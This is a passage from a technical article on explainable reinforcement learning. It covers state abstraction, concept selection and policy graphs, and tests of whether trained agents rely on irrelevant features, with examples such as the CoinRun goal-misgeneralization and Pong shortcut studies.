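| 4 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Both actions are equally likely to bring a reward now, and nearly all of the difference between them arises on the second step. After $a_0$ the agent is probably in $c_3$, where it can stay and expect another reward of 0.82. After $a_1$ it is probably in $c_1$, where both actions lead to a low-reward state with probability 0.9. The second step contributes $0.95 \times (0.82 - 0.24) \approx 0.55$ to the difference in discounted reward, and later steps reduce the total to about 0.5.

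One way to test this explanation comes from Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a maze in which a key lies slightly out of the agent's way and unlocks a door to a shortcut. If someone blocks the door, an optimal agent no longer fetches the key, so it must have wanted the key for the sake of the door. Their *strategic link score* measures how much less likely a decision becomes when a later one is unavailable:

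$$\text{score} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the normal policy and $\pi_{\text{blocked}}$ is the policy the agent would plan if it knew it could not make the later decision. In the four-state task, suppose the agent may no longer take $a_0$ in $c_3$, so it cannot stay there. The two actions in $c_0$ then have equal value, 10.18. If the agent breaks ties at random, the probability of taking $a_0$ in $c_0$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the score is 0.5. The preference for $a_0$ in $c_0$ therefore depends entirely on being able to stay in $c_3$.

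This explanation depends on keeping $c_1$ and $c_3$ separate. If a model merged them, both actions would lead from $c_0$ to the merged state with probability 0.9 and bring the same reward, so the actions would be identical in the model.

A model of all 64 observations does contain the explanation, but it is hard to find. Because the noise bits change by themselves, the diagram has 4,096 arrows instead of 16. It is also hard to see from any single node that the agent can hold $c_3$. Each noise bit stays the same with probability 0.9, so an agent that takes $a_0$ in one of the observations containing $c_3$ sees the same observation again only 59% of the time. To see that the agent can hold $c_3$, a reader would first have to notice that the 16 nodes containing it belong together.

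### A correct policy with the wrong reasons

Grouping the states by best action describes the policy even more briefly than the core diagram does. The grouping shows what the agent does in every state but not why, and a model built on these groups can suggest false reasons. If we build one by giving both members of each group equal weight, the expected next rewards are as follows.

| Group | Next reward after $a_0$ | Next reward after $a_1$ |
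|---|---|---|
| $\{c_0, c_3\}$ | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| $\{c_1, c_2\}$ | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Planning with this model produces the best policy, but a reader would wrongly conclude from the model that the agent always takes the action with the higher immediate reward. The agent does so in $c_3$ and $c_2$, where the better action brings 0.82 and the other 0.18. In $c_0$ and $c_1$, the immediate rewards are equal, and the agent chooses for the sake of later ones.

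Hüyük and Doshi-Velez give an example in which even a perfect description of the policy doesn't explain why the agent follows it. An agent makes two decisions in a row, choosing $A_1$ or $A_2$ each time. Under one reward function, $A_2$ earns 0.5 at first, compared with 1 for $A_1$, but leads to a state where $A_2$ earns 2.5. Under another, $A_2$ always earns 1.5 and $A_1$ always earns 1. The best policy under both is to take $A_2$ twice, for a total of 3, but the agent gives up immediate reward for a larger later one only under the first. The difference matters to a person who normally takes $A_1$ twice, for a total of 2, and who follows the advice to take $A_2$ at the first decision but returns to $A_1$ at the second. This person earns 1.5 under the first reward function and 2.5 under the other.

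*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates methods that make an agent's policy readable from methods that make its decision problem readable. Best-action groups do the first and core states do the second. A readable decision problem also helps answer what would happen if the rules changed. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared groups that predict action values with groups that predict rewards by reusing both in two new versions of a lock-opening task. Value-based groups made learning slower than no grouping in both versions. Reward-based groups made it much faster in one and slower in the other, so they carry over only when the same states are equivalent in the new task.

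### Choosing concepts by the decisions they separate

The states in these examples have labels such as $c_0$, which mean nothing to a user. Another approach starts with yes-or-no questions that people understand, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", and gives the agent only the answers to a few of them. Researchers call these questions *concepts*. A network called the concept predictor answers them from an image, and a policy chooses an action based on the answers. If the agent makes a bad decision, a person can check whether the predictor got an answer wrong and correct that answer.

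Designers usually choose the concepts by hand, which takes expertise and may not work well. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), experts and non-experts designed several kinds of help for learning agents, and the state abstractions they designed sped up learning very little. Raman, Milani and Fang automate the choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), treats all states with the same answers as one group and tries to keep states with different action values apart. It measures the difference between two states by their *Q-distance*:

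$$D(s,s') = \max_a \bigl|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\bigr|.$$

From a bank of $K$ concepts, DRS chooses at most $k$. Let $x_j$ be 1 if it chooses concept $j$, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if the chosen concepts separate $s$ from $s'$. The method solves

$$\min_{x,\,Y}\ \sum_{s,s'} D(s,s')\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j \le k, \qquad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\, \mathbb{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')],$$

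and must also separate at least a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs of states in which the best actions differ. The sum adds up the Q-distances of all pairs that remain together. The condition on $Y$ lets a pair count as separated only if at least one chosen concept has different answers for its two states.

The paper illustrates the idea with a ring of four positions. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and it earns 1 per step at positions 1 and 3. The designer may choose one of two concepts, "is the position even?" or "is it divisible by 3?". The first yields a reward of 9.5 and the second 9.1. These figures match a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting position. With the first concept, the agent stays at odd positions, which are worth 10, and moves away from even ones, which are worth 9. With the second, positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same to the agent, so it must take the same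 action at all three. The best choice is to move in one fixed direction until it reaches position 3, but this makes the agent leave position 1, where it should have stayed.

DRS chooses concepts that help the agent act well, and these may not be the concepts that explain the action. Suppose DRS can choose one concept for the four-state task from a bank of three, each of which splits the core states into pairs.

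| Concept | Groups | Total Q-distance left inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is a reward likely on entering this state? | $\{c_1,c_3\}$, $\{c_0,c_2\}$ | 2.17 |
| Is the state's number 2 or higher? | $\{c_2,c_3\}$, $\{c_0,c_1\}$ | 2.17 |
| Is $a_0$ the best action? | $\{c_0,c_3\}$, $\{c_1,c_2\}$ | 0.66 |

DRS would choose the last concept, and the agent would act perfectly. But that concept forms the same groups that led to the wrong reason in $c_0$ and $c_1$. Any two of the three concepts together separate all four core states and restore the explanation. A designer who wants to explain the agent's decisions, as well as have it make good ones, may therefore have to allow more concepts than the agent needs for acting.

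### How well the selected concepts work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on the pole-balancing task CartPole, a grid world called MiniGrid, the video games Pong and Boxing, and a simulator of blood glucose in people with diabetes. They let it choose a quarter of the available concepts (3 of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid). When the agent always received correct answers, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the glucose simulator, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, DRS consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out.

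The concept predictor has to be accurate too. In CartPole, three concepts scored 77 out of 100 when the predictor was 95% accurate, but could score no higher than 43 when it was 85% accurate. A second version of the method, DRS-log, accounts for these errors. If a concept's true value differs between two states and the predictor is right with probability $\delta$, its answers differ with probability $\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$, which is about 0.91 at 95% accuracy and 0.75 at 85%.

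To test corrections, the researchers trained the predictors and most of the policies for less time, then replaced a random half of the predicted concepts with their true values. Agents with concepts from DRS then earned the most reward in all four environments, by 87% in MiniGrid, 40% in CartPole, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. They had also earned the most before the corrections, so these margins don't measure how much the corrections helped. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. A program made all the corrections, so the experiment shows that correct values help the agent, but it doesn't show whether people can spot the wrong ones.

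The researchers also tried DRS on bird photographs, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand. DRS chose the same 112, but so did a simple rule that picks the concepts whose answers vary most, so the match is weak evidence for DRS in particular.

### What the loss bound guarantees

Raman and colleagues support their method with a bound from the theory of approximate state abstraction. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest Q-distance between any two states in the same group. An agent that uses the groups loses at most

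$$V^*(s) - V_\phi(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the loss is zero. For other values the guarantee can be very weak. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound is 800 times $\epsilon$.

In the four-state task, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two most similar states, with a Q-distance of about 0.09. Merging them gives a bound of about 70 on the loss. Even an agent that entered a high-reward state on every step would have a value of only $0.9/0.05 = 18$, so the bound excludes no possible loss. The actual loss is zero, because $a_1$ is the best action in both states. The bound would fall below 18 only if $\epsilon$ were less than 0.0225. In the ring of four positions, the worse concept has a bound of 380, although no policy is worth more than 10 and the largest actual loss is 0.9.

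A bound of this kind is weak because it has to hold for every possible task, including the worst one. DRS may still choose well, but the reason to trust it is the experiments rather than the theory. The proof that DRS finds the smallest possible $\epsilon$ also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments. The proof sets $\rho$ to 0 and requires DRS to separate pairs in order of Q-distance, largest first. In the experiments, the researchers set $\rho$ to 0.75 and dropped the ordering because it lowered performance.

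The bound also covers only lost reward, so a merged model that loses the agent no reward may still mislead a user about what happens next, as the model built on best-action groups does.

### Short explanations from large models

A full diagram is useful only if it is small. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, keep the large model and shorten the explanation of each decision instead. A *factored* MDP describes its states by variables, such as the courses a student has passed. Khan and colleagues write the value of an action as a sum of terms. Each term is a reward $r_i$ multiplied by $\lambda_i$, the expected discounted number of times the agent will receive it. They sort the terms by how much each contributes and keep the first $k$, choosing the smallest $k$ for which

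$$\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i\, r_{\min} > Q(s,a') \quad \text{for every other action } a'.$$

Each omitted term is assigned the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$. If the chosen action still has a higher value than the alternatives, the remaining terms are enough to prove that it is best.

The explanations were short even for very large problems. An MDP for recommending university courses had 117.4 million states, but every explanation needed only one or two terms. Another MDP, for prompting people with dementia while they washed their hands, had 207,360 states, and its explanations needed two to six of the 19 possible terms. These tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

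Khan and colleagues' method can prove that an action is best without showing how it leads to reward. For $a_0$ in $c_0$, the proof needs only one term, the expected number of discounted visits to a high-reward state, which is about 16.8 after $a_0$ compared with 16.2 after $a_1$. The proof is valid, but it groups $c_1$ and $c_3$ together because they bring the same reward, so it doesn't show that the agent can hold one and not the other.

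Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the diagram instead. Their *abstract policy graph* has a node for each group of states that the agent treats alike, and arrows with the probabilities of moving between groups. The algorithm first separates states by the action the agent takes. Within each group it then looks for the yes-or-no feature that makes the most difference to the value of the state. The importance of a feature $f$ is the size of

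$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1},$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm splits the group on the most important feature and repeats this until no feature exceeds a threshold.

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on simulated factories in which making one item may require others. As the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes in its graph grew more slowly than the number of item types. In factories with 32,768 states, a graph built from only a tenth of the states identified which features mattered in a given state with over 93% accuracy. It also predicted the agent's future actions reliably when the outcome of each action was certain. When outcomes were random, its accuracy declined with each further step.

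The four-state task shows what such a graph can miss. Topin and Veloso's guideline is to set the threshold to the smallest gap between the best and second-best action values, which is 0.49 here. The values within $\{c_0, c_3\}$ and within $\{c_1, c_2\}$ differ by less than 0.1, so the algorithm stops after separating states by action and produces a graph with two nodes. Built from data on the agent's long-run behaviour, this graph gives a 45% chance that $a_0$ will follow $a_1$, but the true chance is 90% from $c_1$ and zero from $c_2$. A lower threshold would recover all four states and show the detour from $c_2$ through $c_1$ and $c_0$ to $c_3$. It still would not show why the agent rejects $a_1$ in $c_0$, because the graph contains only the actions the agent takes.

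Later policy graphs can fill this gap. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes graphs that estimate both the agent's choices, $P(a \mid s)$, and the environment's response, $P(s' \mid a, s)$. With data on actions the agent usually avoids, such a graph could show where those actions lead.

### Evidence from people

Khan and colleagues showed their course recommendations to 37 computer science students. Each student rated three explanations from the system and two from human advisers, so the system's explanations received 111 ratings in total.

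| Response to the system's explanations | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Understood it without further information | 59% (65 of 111) |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% (84 of 111) |
| Said it helped with the decision | 71% (79 of 111) |
| Wanted information beyond the explanation | 69% (77 of 111) |

In 26 cases the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of these the explanation changed the student's mind. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% chose the advisers' and the system's together, 32% the advisers' alone and 11% the system's alone.

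These figures show that many students found short explanations useful, but not that they could predict what the system would recommend next or notice when it was wrong. A student who changes their mind may have understood the reason or simply trusted the computer. Khan and colleagues also didn't vary the number of variables in the model, so we can't tell from the study whether a smaller model would have helped.

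Other researchers have directly measured how well people predict an agent's decisions. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a summary of an agent's policy in a grid world or a simulated HIV treatment. They practised on three decisions and then predicted nine more in situations that the summary had not included. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to testing the effect of fewer variables. Its participants watched demonstrations by a robot and then predicted its behaviour in new environments. Some participants saw demonstrations that masked certain features at first, but everyone had to learn about the same three features in each environment, so the study varied how the features were introduced rather than how many there were.

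A test of core states could use the same measure. One group would study the four-state diagram and another would study the 64-observation diagram. Both would then predict the agent's actions before and after a change in the rewards. Predictions after the change would be especially informative, because someone can memorise a policy without understanding the reasons for it.

### Groups without names

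*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that an advantage of abstract states is that people only have to understand how the method groups states and how it summarises the policy. When the groups are learned, the grouping can be hard to understand. GOEI's rule for grouping is a table with an entry for every observation, and the observations in a group may have nothing visible in common. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem with small state machines that other researchers had extracted from neural networks. People could see from the machines that a policy contained cycles, but not what the individual states meant.

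Some methods avoid the problem by building groups from features that already have names. An abstract policy graph can describe a node as "all states where items 2 and 3 are present", and DRS starts from a bank of concepts that people understand. CAPS, which Saulières also covers, describes each abstract state in a sentence.

When the observations offer no such names, names can be based on the diagram instead. In the four-state task, $c_3$ is the high-reward state that the agent can stay in, and $c_1$ is the high-reward state that it has to leave. These names describe the states' roles, which a user needs to know to follow the plan, but they don't help the user recognise a state in a camera image. Calling both states just "high reward" would hide the difference that explains the agent's choice in $c_0$.

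### Large cores and missing factors

Removing noise does not always leave a small model. A robot that must deliver ten different parcels in a building with 50 places has 51,200 core states if it can be in any place and each parcel may or may not have arrived. All of them matter for the remaining reward, but nobody could take in a diagram that large. The robot's owner would need a shorter account of each decision, such as a minimal sufficient explanation or a strategic link between picking up one parcel and delivering another. Those methods need a model, and the core is a good one to use. But Takahashi and colleagues' phrase "almost straightforward" applies only to tasks about as small as theirs.

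A compact model may also leave out what the user asks about. Many of the students in Khan and colleagues' study wanted the system to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of each course, none of which the model included. In most cases where a student still disagreed with a recommendation, such a factor was the reason. Neither an explanation of the existing model nor a smaller core could have changed these students' minds, because the reward function was incomplete and the core contains only what affects the reward.

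The students also often asked why one choice was better than another they preferred. A core model can answer this because it predicts what follows from every action, but it cannot answer questions about side effects. For example, a delivery robot may frighten ducks as it passes a pond, but its core model does not include the ducks. The owner can learn from the model that the ducks made no difference to the robot's choice of route. To find out whether another route would have avoided frightening them, the owner would need a model that also predicts what happens to the ducks.

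## Whether a trained agent really ignores the noise

A core model explains the delivery robot's choice of route only if the robot used that model to choose. A neural network that worked from the whole camera image might have reacted to the ducks.

A variable is *relevant to a task* if it affects the rewards an agent can get. An agent *relies on* a variable if changing that variable alone would change what the agent does. Core states describe what is relevant to the task. They also describe what the agent relies on when it makes every decision using only the core state, as in GOEI.

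### Two agents that act alike in training

Suppose the four-state task has a coloured background, which is red in $c_0$ and $c_3$ and blue in $c_1$ and $c_2$. The colour doesn't affect the rewards or the movement between states, but the best action is always $a_0$ on red and $a_1$ on blue. One agent uses the core state to choose the best action, while another uses only the colour. Both take the same action at every step and earn 0.77 per step, so we can't distinguish them by their behaviour in training.

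Takahashi and colleagues' definition of a redundantly observable problem rules out such a match, because any core state can appear with any noise pattern. Real training environments may well contain one, and the agent can then earn the same reward by relying on the colour as by relying on the core state.

To separate the two agents, a tester can hold the core state $c$ fixed, replace the noise $n$ with a different pattern $n'$, and measure how much the action probabilities change:

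$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid c, n) - \pi(a \mid c, n')\bigr|.$$

$D$ is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the agent switches completely to other actions. An agent that takes $a_0$ with probability 0.95 on red and 0.60 on blue has $D = 0.35$.

A score of 0 is not enough, because an agent that always takes $a_0$ also scores 0. The tester also needs to run the opposite test, holding the noise fixed and changing the core. The table shows both scores for three agents, along with their reward per step when the colour matches the best action, when it is random, and when it is always wrong.

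| What the agent does | $D$ when the colour changes | $D$ when $c_0$ becomes $c_1$ | Reward: matching, random, wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the core state | 0 | 1 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Reads the colour | 1 | 0 | 0.77, 0.46, 0.18 |
| Always takes $a_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

### How the test can mislead

Testing only a few swaps can miss a problem. Suppose an agent in the 64-observation task acts correctly unless the first two noise bits are both 1. If both start at 0, changing just one of them doesn't affect the agent's action. Each core state has 120 pairs of noise patterns, 48 of which would expose the fault. A tester could try all 120, but couldn't try every background that a camera might record.

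The test can also exaggerate a problem, because an agent may switch between two equally good actions, which does no harm. A tester who knows the action values can correct for this by weighting each change by the value it loses. For the agent that reads the colour, a wrong colour reduces the discounted reward by 1.03 in $c_3$ but by only about 0.5 in each of the other states, assuming that the agent acts well afterwards.

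Unrealistic changes are harder to deal with. If a tester covers a duck with a grey box, the agent may react to the box because it has never seen one. The replacement should look like something the agent could have encountered, and it must leave the core state unchanged. If the agent has a memory, the tester also has to change the noise in earlier observations, because the original noise may still affect the decision.

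The tester also has to know which parts of an observation are core and which are noise, and be able to change them separately. This is easy in a simulator with named variables, but with camera images someone has to edit the image or learn a representation that separates the factors. Researchers who build image filters usually measure return instead. A high return with a video playing in the background shows that the video does little harm on average, but the agent may still be reacting to it.

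### The brake light

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

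This kind of mistake is called *causal confusion*. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its typical symptoms as low error on recorded data and poor performance once the agent acts for itself. For example, if an expert alternates between braking for 20 steps and driving for 20 steps, a network that copies the previous action is right 95% of the time. But if the network takes over the car with the brake off, it never brakes.

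De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion in five tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to the observations. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small digit in a corner of the screen. Agents given this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match agents without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better in recordings they had not trained on, but earned less reward when they played.

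*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had planted the misleading variable themselves. It studies a more natural case, in which an agent sees several past observations and can work out the previous action from them. De Haan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better than one that did not. When driving in the game, however, it covered only 54% of the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

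To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random masks that hid different parts of the observation. They then let it act with various masks and used the total rewards to estimate which parts were worth keeping. In the hill and hopping tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions after tens of trial runs. For Pong, they first compressed each image into 30 numbers, which allow more than a billion masks. They searched these efficiently by assuming that each number contributes separately to the score. When they replaced the numbers their method had rejected and redrew the image, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed the same.

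The method depends on having separate factors to mask. The researchers checked this in the hill task by mixing the car's position, its speed and the previous action, so that each input number combined all three. The score fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a version that asked the expert for advice instead of using rewards.

Pfrommer and colleagues need neither rewards nor further advice from the expert, but they must be able to choose the starting state of each demonstration. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert's actions.

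Reinforcement learning gives an agent some protection against mistakes like relying on the brake light, because the agent experiences the consequences of its own actions. A car that never started to brake would crash in training and lose reward. But this doesn't help when the background matches the core whatever the agent does.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a match of this kind into the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so they vary widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

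The researchers then put the coin in random places. This is the second half of the swapping test, which changes the core and keeps the rest the same. The agents generally ignored the coin and still went to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles on the way. This suggests that they had learned to move right rather than to fetch the coin.

Counting the coins such an agent collects can make it look better than it is. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got it in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent can pick up a coin because it lies on the way, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for chance pickups by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat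 less often than the invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could then find coins in any position.

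The coloured background shows why rare exceptions can work. If the colour is wrong on a random 2% of steps, an agent that reads the colour earns 0.75 per step instead of 0.77. The difference is small, but the agent can now earn more by reading the core state, which it couldn't when the colour was always right. Training may still not find this improvement. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

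Sometimes the training environment doesn't determine which variable is the core. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both colour and shape had identified the reward perfectly in training, so the choice counts as a mistake only if the designer intended the agent to go by shape.

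Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of one agent can rely on different things. Their agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values during training. In CoinRun, the critic had learned to associate value with a location, while the actor had learned to move right. The critic's values would therefore not explain the actor's choices.

### Watching the wrong paddle

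In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball past a computer-controlled opponent, which follows the ball up and down. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle.

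Researchers built agents called SCoBots whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts with a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and passes these to a decision tree that chooses the action. In Pong, the researchers found that the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

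They then made the opponent invisible while leaving it in the game. In the normal game, the SCoBots had scored 17.2 and ordinary deep networks 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play.

The agents had not seen a screen without an opponent before, so unfamiliarity might explain some of their failure. In a second variant, the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, so the agent can infer little about the ball's location from the opponent's position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops in this variant as well.

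The position of the opponent's paddle affects whether a shot scores, so it isn't strictly noise, but an agent can play well without knowing it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it scored 17.5 and could also play against an invisible opponent. It used steep shots that are hard for the opponent to return.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without relying on noise. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points. The SCoBots and deep networks learned to stay at the bottom and punch. They responded to what was relevant to the reward, but the reward favored the wrong behavior. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the child, the agents completed the level.

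### Newer agents and easier games

Blüml and colleagues extended this work to more games and algorithms, from DQN (2015) to i-DQN (2025). They released more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. Most variations make the game easier, because an agent's failure on a harder game could be due to the added difficulty. In one variation of Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still.

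To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers had about 130 people play 15 games and one variation of each. Each person practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

The agents did much worse on most of the variations. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Its average over a wider set of variations remained above that of expert humans. Agents that receive a list of objects handled colour changes well but scored much lower after most gameplay changes. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games.

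Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The colour changes support this more directly than the gameplay changes, because they don't change the game's rules. Stopping the cars changes how the core state evolves, so even an agent that uses only the chicken and the cars might fail, because it has learned to cross between moving cars and has never seen a stationary one. GOEI's agent also needed new experience when the transitions changed, although its groups contained no noise.

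All of these agents learned their games from scratch. An agent built on a language model starts with a lot of knowledge from text, so it might avoid some of these mistakes or make others. A tester could use the same method on it, for example by changing the names of irrelevant files in its instructions and comparing the probabilities of its next action before and after. The hard part is making sure that the new wording doesn't also change the task.

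### Saliency maps and causal summaries

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In Pong, such maps marked the ball and both paddles, so the deep networks seemed to be playing sensibly. The opponent's paddle did matter to the networks, but a map can't show whether an agent is using it to aim past the opponent or to guess where the ball is. Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent, but that researchers then have to test those hypotheses by changing the environment.

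A *counterfactual* explanation comes closer to such a test because it identifies a change in the input that would have changed the agent's action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that few methods in the field produce explanations of this kind.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, change the agent's actions instead of its observations. They add a small random shift to each action in an episode and record the total reward. From many such episodes, they learn a single number $Z$ that summarises the states and actions and explains as much of the variation in reward as possible. They train the summary so that shifting the actions changes $Z$ and the reward as a simple linear model predicts. Plots of the weights in $Z$ show which positions and movements, at which times, go with high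 or low reward.

The method found faults that an average score would hide. One agent had learned to swing a pendulum upright but did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the two directions are mirror images of the same task. Another agent failed to hold the pendulum steady at the top, and the summary showed in which direction more force would have helped. For a simulated table-tennis robot, the summary linked low reward to swinging the arm too early and to balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. An analysis of 400 missed balls agreed with the patterns in the balls' positions.

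These results show what affects an agent's success, which may differ from what the agent reads. For example, the agent that reads the core state and the agent that reads the colour would receive the same summary. After a random change of action, the colour still matches the new core state, so both agents keep acting alike. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to change the colour separately from the core state.

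Kekić and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of systems, the exact summary is unique apart from its scale and starting point. The proof assumes that the summary stays exact under shifts to any of the state or action variables. In the pendulum and table-tennis experiments, they shifted only actions, so the proof doesn't show that those summaries are unique. They also say agents that learn from images may need extra steps, such as dividing each image into objects.

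### Information that gets around a bottleneck

SCoBots and the agents built with Decision-Relevant Selection make their decisions from a small set of named concepts, which acts as a bottleneck. *Leakage* occurs when other information reaches the decision. Delfosse and colleagues mention a model by Zabounidis and colleagues that allows this by design, through an optional layer that passes unnamed information to the part that chooses actions. SCoBots have no such layer.

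Leakage can also happen through the concepts themselves. Suppose a network outputs the probability that the ball is above the paddle, and gives 0.97 on a red background and 0.91 on a blue one. A person would read both as "yes", but a policy that receives the exact number can use it to distinguish the colours. Rounding the output to yes or no removes this difference, but the colour can still affect the decision if the network is wrong more often on blue than on red.

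A readable bottleneck also doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong concept. The first SCoBots in Pong had no hidden channel, yet they followed the opponent's paddle just as the deep networks did. With SCoBots, though, the researchers could see the mistake in the decision tree and remove the paddle from the agent's inputs.

### What a built-in core guarantees, and what it costs

If an agent chooses its actions based only on the group $\phi(o)$ that an observation $o$ belongs to, it has the same action probabilities for any two observations in the same group. Any change to an observation that leaves its group the same therefore has a score of exactly 0, including changes nobody has thought to test.

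An explanation fitted after training has no such guarantee. For the agent that reads the colour, a four-state diagram would correctly predict every action in the training data but give the wrong reason for each one. The diagram's predictions would fail as soon as the colour stopped matching the core state.

But the guarantee depends on which parts of the observation $\phi$ uses. If the colour always matches the core state in training, a neural encoder may learn to output $c_0$ or $c_3$ when the background is red, whatever the core state is. The supposed core state would then carry colour information into the agent's decisions. GOEI's table avoids this particular mistake because it contains no data on $c_0$ with a blue background, so GOEI would have to learn which core state that observation belongs to. With a neural encoder, the tester should change only the noise and check whether the output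 of $\phi$ changes.

Delfosse and colleagues provide some evidence about the loss in performance. The table gives scores on seven of their nine games, each averaged over three training runs. The researchers gave the unguided SCoBots the full list of concepts. For the guided ones, they removed concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Deep network | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots |
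|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |

The unguided SCoBots did at least about as well as the deep networks, so the bottleneck itself seems not to have lowered scores much. However, the deep networks did far better with the same amount of training in an older version of the games, scoring 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

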